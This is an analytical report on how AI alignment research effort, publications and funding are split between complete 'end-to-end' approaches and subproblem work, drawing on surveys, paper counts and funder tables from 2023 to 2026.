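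The researchers rated statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, then predicted how the community would respond. They generally disagreed that current research was on track to solve alignment before the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things people can). They also disagreed that current research covered the plausible approaches well. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

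In an open letter, AE Studio later said that fewer than one in ten of the "top alignment researchers" it surveyed believed today's methods would solve the core problem in time. It had recruited respondents through forum posts, and most had less than two years' experience, so "top" is an overstatement. The scale also had a neutral option, so the rest didn't necessarily disagree.

The survey also asked researchers how promising they found different kinds of work, using the categories of the 2023 shallow review. They rated evaluations and interpretability highest, followed by methods for controlling models, then getting AI to solve the problem, and finally theory. These researchers thought the field was leaving promising approaches unexplored, but they were least enthusiastic about theory, the category that contained all five of the review's end-to-end entries.

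These answers are compatible, because someone can expect most theoretical work to fail and still think the field has explored too little of it. But the survey didn't ask whether more people should work on theory, or on complete solutions of any kind, so its results don't show whether the researchers held this view.

AE Studio suspects that researchers like evaluations and interpretability because they can make measurable and prestigious progress there quickly. It thinks the field may have settled on locally attractive work that won't solve the whole problem. AE Studio acknowledges its own interest, since it pursues neglected approaches that would probably count as theory.

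Another, simpler explanation is that the ranking partly reflects how many researchers work in each area. People tend to work on what they find promising, so a survey of a field with many interpretability researchers and few theorists will probably rank interpretability above theory, whichever is better.

In 2025, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues ran a larger exercise, *Expert Survey*, inviting 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research. The 53 who responded rated only the areas they knew. They scored each area's importance by whether solving its core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and its tractability by whether an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant progress. Each area's "promise" was the product of its two average scores, with a maximum of 25.

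Six of the ten most promising areas concerned better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The highest-scoring area, at 21.25, was the study of how new abilities emerge as models grow, but only three people rated its importance and four its tractability. Respondents considered eight areas highly important but not tractable on this budget. One was eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it really knows, which was the ARC plan in Soares's audit.

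Several features of the survey put complete solutions at a disadvantage. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a two-year horizon disfavors research that takes longer to produce results. They also set the threshold for severe harm at more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, so a plan for surviving superintelligence gets no extra credit for addressing a much larger danger. They list iterated amplification under scalable oversight, as one of the 105 areas. Respondents could rate it as a technique, but they had no way to say whether enough people were trying to put together a whole solution.

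*"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, an older survey, asked researchers to estimate the risk to humanity's future from doing too little technical safety research. Their median answer was 20% and their mean about 30%. Such a risk could justify expanding the field even if researchers kept dividing their time the same way.

### Whether a small share is a mistake

Nguyen and Barnett took no position on whether it was bad that so few people worked directly on aligning superintelligence. Their readers argued about it, and much of the argument was about whether people can solve alignment by trial and error.

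One reader argued that theoretical work on alignment had slumped because of how AI had developed. Researchers once expected that building human-level AI would require deep insights into intelligence, which would also help control it. Instead, companies got there with data, computing power and a lot of experimentation. On this view, researchers will achieve alignment the same way, by studying narrow questions about current models.

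Others replied that experiments on superintelligence are different because the first failure could kill everyone. Theory might be very hard, but people can do it beforehand. Readers then debated the history of engineering, including rockets, nuclear reactors and stealth aircraft, and found examples for both sides. The most helpful example was canning. People learned to preserve food by heating it long before they knew about germs, so they didn't need the theory. But someone who understood germs might have thought of boiling the can on the first try, and theory could help in the same way if alignment has to work the first time.

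Christiano disputed part of this history. He said that many theorists had long expected that systems like today's might scale to AGI, and that ARC's methods are meant for such systems. He also said the share of incremental work might rightly grow as AI improves, because the problems of real systems get closer to the ones theorists worry about, which makes experiments on those systems more informative.

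Some evidence suggests that incremental work is going well. Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Models learn a lot about human values from human writing, and they have improved gradually enough for developers to learn from their mistakes. Garriga-Alonso doesn't expect any single new model to gain a decisive advantage. If that holds, early failures would be survivable.

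Dalrymple's change of mind is more surprising, because he wrote both the list of 13 core problems and a complete plan to address them. He lowered his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, assuming no further progress on alignment. If he is right, complete routes matter less than they seemed to when he drew up the list. The remaining risk is still very large, though, and removing it might take a complete solution.

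Google DeepMind has given a more practical reason for favouring incremental work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), its safety plan, concentrates on methods that could be useful soon. It leaves out agent foundations because that research is not yet mature enough for the company to be confident it will help. Nguyen and Barnett put Google DeepMind's agent foundations researchers on their short list, so the company does employ some people to work on ideas it doesn't currently rely on. This is a sensible hedge, but it also shows how a field of careful organisations could end up with very little long-term research, because each has good reasons to wait for ideas to mature and they won't mature unless somebody works on them.

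*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with experts in the field, found that one of the most common criticisms of the AI safety movement was that it relied too much on theoretical argument. The sample may not have been representative.

The case for more work on complete solutions is strongest where current methods have been tested least. In the same Transformer article, Jan Leike of Anthropic, who favours improving safeguards step by step, says researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, agrees that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says that basic scalable oversight has worked better than expected, but that many things start to break down once models are far beyond human ability. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*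 (2026) similarly says that more capable models have also become more aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. The success of incremental work so far is good evidence about the next model or two, but much weaker evidence about later ones.

Soares adds an argument from diversification that doesn't depend on any one theory being promising. If n plans each have an independent probability p of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is

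1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 2%, the chance that at least one plan works is 10% for five plans and 87% for a hundred. Soares similarly writes that a hundred fairly uncorrelated plans might put the odds in humanity's favour even if each looked unlikely to work. The lack of correlation matters a lot, because a hundred plans that share the same mistaken assumption are no better than one.

None of this shows what the right share would be. But the logarithmic model behind the case for neglected topics, applied to both kinds of work at once, makes clear what someone has to believe in order to call the present share too small. Suppose n_e people work on complete routes and n_s on subproblems, and the value of their research is

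a · ln(n_e) + b · ln(n_s),

where a and b represent how promising each kind of work is. One more person adds about a/n_e to the first kind or b/n_s to the second. The best division makes these equal, which happens when the end-to-end share is a/(a + b). A share of 5%, the main estimate for 2023, is therefore right for someone who thinks subproblem work is 19 times as promising. Someone who thinks it is only 10 times as promising should want a share of about 9%.

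We can't tell from the surveys which of these people is right, because a ranking that puts theory last doesn't show whether researchers think it is half as promising as interpretability or a twentieth as promising. The model also simplifies real research, since a complete plan may need results from subproblem work before it can make progress.

Christiano's position is probably the best guide, despite his connection to ARC. He thinks far more people work on alignment than Nguyen and Barnett believe, and he values the incremental work most of them do. But he also thinks the field underrates scalable and foundational research, so one can reject the claim that almost nobody works on alignment and still want more people working on complete solutions.

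The definition can still change the advice. Under the wide definition, the 2023 share was 13%, so the person who wanted 9% would conclude that too many people already worked on complete routes. That would be a mistake if the extra agendas were more promising than the original five, because a wider category may also deserve a larger share.

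## What publication counts add, and whom they miss

Papers are easier to count than people, but a count of papers measures only the work that researchers finish and release. Some kinds of research also produce papers much faster than others.

Suppose a share s of researchers work on end-to-end agendas, and each of them publishes k times as many papers as someone doing subproblem work. The end-to-end share of papers is then

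k·s / (k·s + 1 − s).

If 5% of researchers work on complete routes and everyone publishes equally often, their share of papers is also 5%. If they publish a quarter as often as everyone else, it falls to 1.3%, and if they publish four times as often, it rises to 17%. A paper count is therefore a good guide to the share of researchers only if people on complete routes publish about as often as everyone else.

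### Eighty papers from three companies

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, counts the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. To be counted, a paper had to be relevant to developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. It also had to appear on one of the companies' websites or have a first author who listed one of them as an affiliation.

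They went through the company websites by hand. For arXiv, they wrote a program that searched titles for safety terms, then reviewed the results themselves. Errors in the code excluded some papers from their first version, which they corrected in September 2024. They ended up with 80 papers. They based their 11 categories on existing research agendas and conversations with experts, and put any paper that fitted several categories into the one it fitted best.

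| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering networks) | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness (reliable behaviour on unusual inputs) | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% |
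| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

The category closest to work on complete solutions is safety by design, which covers new ways to build intrinsically safe systems, for example with formal proofs about their behaviour. It has 2 of the 80 papers, or 2.5%. But Delaney and colleagues put iterated amplification and debate in the largest category, together with ordinary training on human ratings. Also counting all 31 papers in that category as work on complete solutions would raise the share to 41%.

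The true figure is probably much closer to 2.5%. Training on human ratings makes chatbots more useful right away, while debate and iterated amplification are too undeveloped to help with current products. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to concentrate on methods with quick benefits.

They also considered whether the neglected categories were likely to grow, by asking whether more research in each would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They expected companies to have little extra incentive to study three of the nearly empty categories: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design.

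However, a category with no papers can grow quickly. The companies had no papers on control by July 2024, but Arb Research's 2025 review lists a control team at Anthropic and 22 outputs on control from across the field.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that the count covers only technical work done before a model's release. The count also leaves out universities and nonprofits, and none of the five end-to-end entries in the 2023 shallow review came from these three companies.

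### Safety papers as a share of AI research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University, has counted far more papers. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. Safety research grew by 312% over that period, but AI research also grew overall. ETO's first count had also put the share at 2%, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*.

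ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that ETO had to write its own definition because the field has no authoritative journal or standard category. The group chose a very broad one and trained a machine learning model to find matching articles, which produces some false positives.

The 45,000 articles come to 7,500 a year, which would be 25 a year for each of the roughly 300 technical researchers in McAleese's 2022 tally. Most of the articles must therefore come from people outside that tally, many of whom probably wouldn't describe their work as alignment. ETO's *AI safety*, which has figures for 2019 to 2024, ranks Carnegie Mellon University first with 646 articles. The ten companies with the most articles include Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts and appliances, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

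ETO doesn't divide these articles by research agenda, so its figures can't show how many concern complete routes. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 count, sorts papers by topic. It covers the 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 by three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), except those from NeurIPS 2026. A language model read each title and abstract and classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

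Interpretability (657 papers) and alignment training (457) make up nearly half of the safety papers. Scalable oversight has 164 papers (7%) and agent foundations has 27 (1.2%). None of the 17 topics corresponds to guaranteed-safe AI or to complete plans. Scalable oversight and agent foundations together make up 8.2% of the papers, but most scalable oversight papers probably study a single technique rather than an end-to-end solution.

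Conference papers are a poor record of the newer topics. The count includes nine papers on control in eight years, fewer than half the number of control outputs Arb Research lists for one year. The count leaves out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

The papers are also hard to attribute to organizations. Google DeepMind has 42 if we count only papers it led, but 107 if we count every paper with at least one co-author from the company.

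### Outputs and staff for the same agendas

Arb Research's 2025 review gives both a staff estimate and a list of "some outputs" for most agendas, so readers can roughly compare the number of papers with the number of people. The lists include forum posts as well as papers.

| Agenda | Outputs listed | Estimated FTEs | Outputs per FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | 44 | 50–100 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Reverse-engineering networks | 33 | 100–200 | 0.2–0.3 |
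| Guaranteed-safe AI | 5 | 10–100 | 0.05–0.5 |
| Scientist AI | 2 | 1–10 | 0.2–2 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | 4 | 5–10 | 0.4–0.8 |
| ARC's research on predicting a network's behaviour | 5 | 1–10 | 0.5–5 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Sparse coding has about nine times as many outputs as guaranteed-safe AI, but only 1.4 times as many staff at the midpoints of the staff ranges. The ranges are so wide that the true staff ratio could still be close to nine, since sparse coding could have 100 people and guaranteed-safe AI 10.

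Publication counts probably understate the work on guaranteed-safe AI. Many of the 44 outputs on sparse coding test or modify a single method, and interpretability research doesn't need the largest models, so a small academic team can finish a paper fairly quickly. Safeguarded AI has several large parts, and a team could spend years on one of them before anyone could test the whole plan. The five outputs for guaranteed-safe AI include a workshop report and a benchmark for AI planning, but no working system.

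Arb Research's search may also have missed some work on guaranteed-safe AI, because a mathematics paper written for Safeguarded AI might not mention "AI safety" or "AI alignment" in its abstract. According to *Methodology*, the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that people can already write papers about. Someone still working out what the right problem is may have nothing to list for a long time.

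Some theoretical agendas have many outputs for their size. The learning-theoretic agenda has six for three people, a much higher rate than sparse coding. One of the six links to a whole category of forum posts, so the true number is higher. Theorists who write up their progress in posts do well on Arb Research's lists but badly in a count of conference papers.

The lists are too rough for small differences in the counts to mean much. For example, one of the two outputs listed for Scientist AI, Bengio's agenda, is about the pitfalls of "AI scientist systems", which automate research. This is probably a different topic with a similar name, in which case the agenda has only one output.

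The lists for every agenda except iterative alignment total 754 outputs, with some counted more than once. The safety-by-construction group and the learning-theoretic agenda have 19 of these, or 2.5%, compared with 3.3% of staff, using the midpoints of the staff estimates. Arb Research lists 57 outputs for red-teaming alone. Under the wide definition, complete routes have 48 outputs, or 6.4%, compared with 5.9% of staff.

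These figures imply that k in the formula is about 0.75 for the narrower definition and 1.1 for the wide one. So people on complete routes don't seem to publish much less than others, as long as forum posts count and the staff midpoints are about right. The midpoint is doubtful for guaranteed-safe AI, which has most of the narrower group's staff. If guaranteed-safe AI had only 20 people, the narrower group would have about 1.6% of all staff and its k would be about 1.6.

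### Academics outside the usual lists

Publication counts and headcounts both miss some people. Adding a missing group raises the share of researchers working on complete solutions to alignment if such work is more common in that group than among the people already counted, and lowers it if such work is less common.

The largest missing group is probably academics with no connection to a known safety organisation. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* checked the full text of 954 safety papers from 2026 for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Only 150 papers (16%) had such a link, compared with five of nine in 2019. The search missed perhaps a tenth of affiliations, but most of the growth still clearly comes from outside the groups the tallies cover.

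Gavin Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, tried to estimate how much such people contribute. Leech began with between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, and estimated the relevant share of their work as

(C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and S is the share that aims to make current systems safe. CS is the fraction of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety research that also helps with the long-term problem of controlling highly capable AI. Leech then discounted the result by 80%, assuming that academics working on related problems are much less effective than people working directly on the long-term problem. Leech excluded university groups already in the AI safety field from the academic total.

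This example uses 90,000 academics and invented values of 90% for C, 2% for S, 5% for CS and 20% for SL. The relevant share is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 1.3%, or 1,170 people. After the discount, they are equivalent to 234 dedicated researchers. For comparison, Leech found 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and knew of 37 who worked full time.

Leech concluded that academia's contribution was at least the same order of magnitude as the dedicated field's, but had little confidence in the exact numbers. The estimate is very sensitive to SL, which appears in both terms. If only 2% of short-term safety research helps with the long-term problem, the 234 in the example falls to 23.

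The main objection came from a commenter who argued that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will rarely help with its core problems. The commenter guessed that the dedicated field did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. With 100 dedicated researchers and the 1,170 academics from the example, that would mean a discount of about 96% instead of 80%. Another reader pointed out that animal welfare is still neglected even though a huge number of academics study animals. Leech agreed that weighting by value would be better, and had used headcounts because they were easier.

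Counting academics would almost certainly lower the end-to-end share. Leech's estimate of 580 technical FTEs, which 80,000 Hours later used, includes some academic computer scientists. Replacing the 2023 denominator of 300 with 580 reduces the share from 7.3% to 3.8%. The share would stay at 7.3% only if about 20 of the additional 280 people worked on complete routes.

The actual number is probably lower. Academics have produced some of the theory that end-to-end plans build on, and Leech's examples include AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. But *The role of academia in AI safety* argues that a lack of concrete problems may be keeping excellent researchers out of the field. If so, the academics who join will tend to choose well-defined subproblems.

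### Work that companies don't publish

Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why a company might not publish its safety research. The results might also make models more capable, which would help competitors, and foreign governments could use them. Sometimes nobody wants to take the time to write a paper. These reasons apply more to some topics than others. Interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish, but robustness research can show attackers how to get around a defence, so robustness may be less neglected than its ten papers suggest.

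Companies also release safety research in forms that a count of papers would miss. According to Arb Research, a large amount of OpenAI's public safety work is now in its system cards, the roughly 60-page reports it publishes with new models.

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) had a language model classify the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 posts from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind to estimate how much of each company's published research is about safety. Safety's share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI.

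Readers of Finke's analysis pointed out that it undercounts both safety research and the total. It left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes many of its safety results, and companies publish little of their research on making their best language models more capable. One reader thought the question couldn't be answered from public data at all. This is probably right for safety's share of company research, and it applies even more to complete routes, which are a small part of that safety research.

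Staff figures avoid the problem of secrecy to some extent, because a company may be open about having a team even when it doesn't publish what the team finds. Arb Research's 2025 review puts safety teams at these shares of each company's whole workforce:

| Company | Safety staff |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | under 5% |
| Google DeepMind | under 3% |
| OpenAI | under 3% |
| Meta | under 2% |
| xAI | under 1% |

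These are upper limits, so they can't be turned into headcounts. They are roughly consistent with Glass.ai's average of about 3% for four companies, though the companies differ widely. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of Olson's column, the count included about 200 people at OpenAI but only two or three at xAI. The percentages could also be misleading for Meta, which describes safety as "integrated into" its capabilities research. They are shares of whole workforces, including sales and office staff, so safety's share of researchers alone would be higher.

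Counting the missing company staff could raise or lower the end-to-end share, depending on the definition. Most of them probably work on evaluations, safeguards or the behaviour of current models. But Google DeepMind has a team for automated alignment research, which counts as end-to-end under the wide definition.

Suppose Arb Research's 2025 staff estimates missed 100 people at companies, 30 of whom were trying to automate alignment research. At the midpoints, the main estimate would fall from 3.3% to 3.2%, because none of the 100 would count as end-to-end. The wide estimate, which would include those 30, would rise from 5.9% to 7.1%. Nobody outside the companies knows the real numbers, so the wide estimate is especially uncertain.

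### Small groups with nothing in print

Some groups with ambitious plans publish nothing for a year or more. In 2025, Arb Research knew of no public technical safety output from Conjecture or Coordinal Research, although both were still active. A paper count misses both groups, as do the 2025 staff estimates.

Including them would raise the share slightly. If Conjecture still had the 1–10 FTEs given in the 2024 review, the highest possible share for 2025 would rise from 9.5% to 10.2%. Including research that circulates only in private documents would probably have a similar effect, since early theory often starts that way, but there is no good estimate of how much exists.

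Chinese researchers are a larger gap. ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese, yet China still ranks second in its data, with 12% of safety articles. The shallow reviews draw many of their end-to-end agendas from the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, which are in English, so they could easily miss a Chinese group with a complete plan. But most of the missing Chinese researchers probably work on the same subproblems as academics elsewhere, so counting them would lower the share of researchers working on complete solutions.

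## Who pays for complete routes, and what a few large funders distort

In 2023, the five end-to-end agendas had about 5% of the staff in that year's shallow review but 44% of the money that the reviewers put figures on. Almost all of the agendas' money came from one British government programme. Without that programme, their share would have been 0.5%.

Private money also comes from very few sources. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided about 72% of what the main philanthropic funders of AI safety gave in 2025. The preferences of the few people who allocate this money can affect what researchers work on, how they describe it and whether anyone counts them.

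### What each agenda received

For many agendas, the 2023 review lists "resources", which can mean a year's income, a promised budget or a guess. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* instead lists publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024. Both often give a whole organisation's budget because few grants are for a single agenda.

| | 2023 review | 2024 review |
|---|---|---|
| Open Agency Architecture, later part of guaranteed-safe AI | about £50 million | over $10 million |
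| QACI | at least $438,000 | $55,000 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | no figure | $123,000 |
| Conjecture | "millions" | no figure |
| ARC's theory team | no figure | $1.7 million |
| Superalignment | about $100 million of computing | no figure |
| FAR.AI | $1.5 million | $10.3 million |
| Center for AI Safety | $10.6 million | $9.8 million |
| Redwood Research | $5.3 million | $6.4 million |

The last three are nonprofits that mostly work on subproblems.

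The funding figures in the 2023 review add up to about $143 million, with pounds converted at $1.25. This total counts Redwood's budget once, although it appears under two agendas, and leaves out Superalignment's computing. The Open Agency Architecture and QACI account for $62.9 million of this, or 44%. The other three end-to-end agendas have no usable figure.

The reviewers called the £50 million "very roughly" right. It was a budget for several years, while many of the other figures cover one year. Spread evenly over four years, it would be $15.6 million a year, and the end-to-end share would fall to 17%. The same review listed five FTEs for the agenda, and dividing the full budget among them gives $12.5 million each. No research group spends that much per person, so the £50 million was for work that ARIA, the British agency behind the programme, hoped to fund later.

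The figures in the 2024 review add up to about $98 million. This excludes $4 billion of investment in Anthropic, because nobody knew how much of it would go to safety. Guaranteed-safe AI, the learning-theoretic agenda and QACI account for 10% of the total. The large apparent drop in their share since 2023 comes mainly from a change in the figure listed for guaranteed-safe AI, from £50 million to "over $10 million". The share would be 42% with the old figure, and 0.2% if guaranteed-safe AI were left out.

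The smaller agendas had very little money per person. The learning-theoretic agenda had $123,000 for three people over two years, or about $20,000 per person per year, compared with about $205,000 at FAR.AI. Public records probably miss some of the learning-theoretic agenda's funding, but a tenfold gap is too large for that to explain entirely.

### Superalignment's computing

When OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023, it promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on the project over four years. The $100 million in the 2023 review is an estimate of what that computing power was worth. The wide definition of end-to-end work would require adding this amount to both end-to-end funding and total funding, which raises the end-to-end share from 44% to 67%.

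Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that the team's total computing budget never came close to 20%. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it.

How far OpenAI fell short depends on what it had promised. Quartz repeats one source's complaint that the company never made clear whether it meant 20% each year or 5% a year for four years. Over four years, the first would total 80% of the computing that the secured chips could do in one year, and the second would total 20%.

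OpenAI later told US senators that it had committed at least 20% of the computing it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period". By that account, it could still keep the promise by spending the computing on other safety research by 2027. The promised computing would also become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI grew. Spread evenly over four years, 20% of the 2023 amount is 5% a year, which would be about 0.6% of OpenAI's computing in the fourth year if the total doubled annually.

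### ARIA's cancelled grant

ARIA funded research under Safeguarded AI but cancelled a large part of the plan. Its funding call (ARIA, 2025) offered £18 million to one organisation to run all of "Technical Area 2", which was meant to develop a general-purpose workflow for using powerful AI safely. ARIA had already paid a handful of teams to write full proposals. The grant would have been worth about $22.5 million, more than FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety together had in the 2024 review.

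Applications closed on 1 October 2025, and by 28 November the programme's leaders had called off the selection. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published that day, they said a dedicated workflow seemed much less worthwhile than when they started, because they expected AI to gain many of the necessary capabilities soon anyway. One of them had suggested stopping immediately, and the agency's chief executive agreed.

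ARIA instead put its effort into Technical Area 1, which covers the languages and tools for writing formal models and checking proofs. The programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes a shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics, and a transition to a new phase after Dalrymple's leadership.

ARIA's decision to stop Technical Area 2, which would have used the tools with a powerful AI, makes it much less clear that the money supports an end-to-end agenda. Subtracting only the £18 million from the 2023 figures leaves an end-to-end share of 34%. Someone who thinks that tools for verifying software and chips are subproblem work would subtract the whole £50 million, which brings the share back to 0.5%. ARIA stopped the work because it decided that others would probably do it, not because it had found a flaw in the plan, so its reasons don't settle the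 question.

### Newer money: Resolution, the Alignment Project, LawZero and ARC

The largest recent grant for anything like a complete route is Coefficient Giving's $160 million to Resolution, an organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Nguyen and Barnett, who listed Resolution under its former name, Sequent, said it was "probably" working directly on aligning superintelligence. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far.

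Resolution wants to use AI to speed up theoretical research on alignment, alongside rigorous experiments. It hopes either to make people more confident that alignment methods work or to find out why alignment is hard. That fits the wide definition of end-to-end work, but not the narrower ones, which require a more specific plan.

The $108 million grant to Resolution could noticeably increase the number of people in the field. At $600,000 per person per year, it would pay for 60 people for three years, close to the 66.5 FTEs in the main end-to-end estimate for 2025. The real number will be lower because Resolution also plans to spend heavily on computing and give some of the money to other researchers.

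The UK's Alignment Project spreads its money much more widely. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million, up from £15 million at the start, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The other backers include the Canadian and Australian governments, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA.

One of the first 60 grants went to LawZero for Scientist AI, but the announcement doesn't give the amount. The average grant would be £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to these 60 projects, but it is probably less because the Project plans another round. Of the other two projects described in the announcement, one uses economics to study rules for AI systems and the other tries to make training more predictable. Both address subproblems, although a complete plan might use their results.

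The most recent funding figure for ARC in the agenda reviews is $1.7 million for 2023 and 2024, from the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Resolution's guaranteed funding is more than 60 times that. Counting money would therefore give Resolution far more weight than ARC, although Nguyen and Barnett were more confident that ARC belonged on their list.

### Where the field's money comes from

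McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates how much each main source spent in 2023 on research to reduce the risks from advanced AI. Its figures give these shares:

| Source, 2023 | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 46 | 37% |
| AI companies | 32 | 26% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 30 | 24% |
| Academic research, including a US government programme | 11 | 9% |
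| Long-Term Future Fund | 4 | 3% |
| Individual donors | 2 | 2% |

Most of the money SFF gave away came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, often to individuals, and got much of its money from Open Philanthropy.

The company figure is an estimate and does not come from accounts. McAleese guessed how many safety staff DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture had, multiplied that by a typical salary, and doubled the result to cover other costs, which gave a range of $19–54 million.

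The best source for later years is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a crowdfunding platform for research and other projects. Many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Share | Expected in 2026, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
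| SFF | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | – | 100 | 5% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 3% | 40 | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 2% | 20 | 1% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2% |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 1% | 33 | 2% |
| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | |

These figures cover policy and field-building as well as technical research. Coefficient Giving's own 2025 total for technical safety, security and field-building is $351 million, which would lower its share to 69%. SFF's figure is slightly too high, since *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI at 86% of its $34 million.

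The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index. If s is each funder's share of the total, then

H = Σs².

The Herfindahl index measures how concentrated funding is. It is 1 when one funder provides everything and 0.1 when ten funders give equal amounts. For these funders it was 0.54 in 2025, about the same as if two funders had given equal amounts. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 0.18.

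The index is 0.33 for the expected 2026 figures, the same as it would be with three equal funders. For 2023, it is 0.47 across the three philanthropic funds in McAleese's table, but that list is shorter, which tends to raise the index.

Part of the improvement in 2026 depends on the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In June it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", but it hadn't published a list of them by November. Without the Foundation, H for 2026 is 0.42. An earlier version of *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) also noted that the other big funders had all been in the field for a long time.

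Some of these funders also share a donor. Coefficient Giving's main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million in SFF's main 2026 round and pledged about $5 million for the first round at Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking platform. Counting this money as one source raises H for 2026 only slightly, to 0.35, but the overlap matters a good deal to a researcher whom Coefficient Giving has turned down and who sees SFF as an independent alternative.

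### Companies and governments

Manifund's table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. McAleese estimated that the large companies spend $400,000 to $600,000 per person per year. At those rates, the 85 FTEs he later counted at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would cost $34–51 million, and the 373 people in Glass.ai's count would cost $149–224 million.

With these amounts added to the philanthropic total for 2025, companies provide between 6% and 28% of the money and Coefficient Giving between 52% and 68%. The companies' true share could be higher, because the salary figures are a few years old and the estimates allow little for computing. Including the post-training teams that do iterative alignment would raise it much further, since 500 to 1,000 people would cost $200–600 million.

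Government spending is even harder to compare. The 2024 review lists $16 million for the UK's AI Security Institute, $10 million for its American counterpart and $18 million for a research programme at the US National Science Foundation. Open Philanthropy had agreed to pay a quarter of that programme's $20 million budget. If it paid a quarter of the $18 million too, governments provided about 40% of all the money in the review, before counting ARIA.

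That is far more than the 9% in McAleese's table, partly because the review has no figures for the companies' safety budgets. The two lists also differ in how announced funding is counted. McAleese mentions the £100 million that the British government promised in April 2023 for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, but leaves it out of the yearly estimates.

### What happens when a large funder changes its mind

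The field has already lost one large funder suddenly. The FTX Future Fund gave an estimated $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. Then the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt, and many recipients of later grants had to return the money.

The Navigation Fund also made a smaller promise of $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found that the money seemed not to have materialised and that the pledge had disappeared from the fund's website. None of this money was specifically for end-to-end agendas, but they are more exposed to such changes because they tend to have fewer funders.

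FAR.AI, by contrast, has several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, a Washington think tank and a fund set up by AI companies among its principal supporters for 2025. If one of them left, the others would probably keep much of the organisation going. Resolution currently has no other funder to turn to if it loses its backing, although it wants to find more once it has results.

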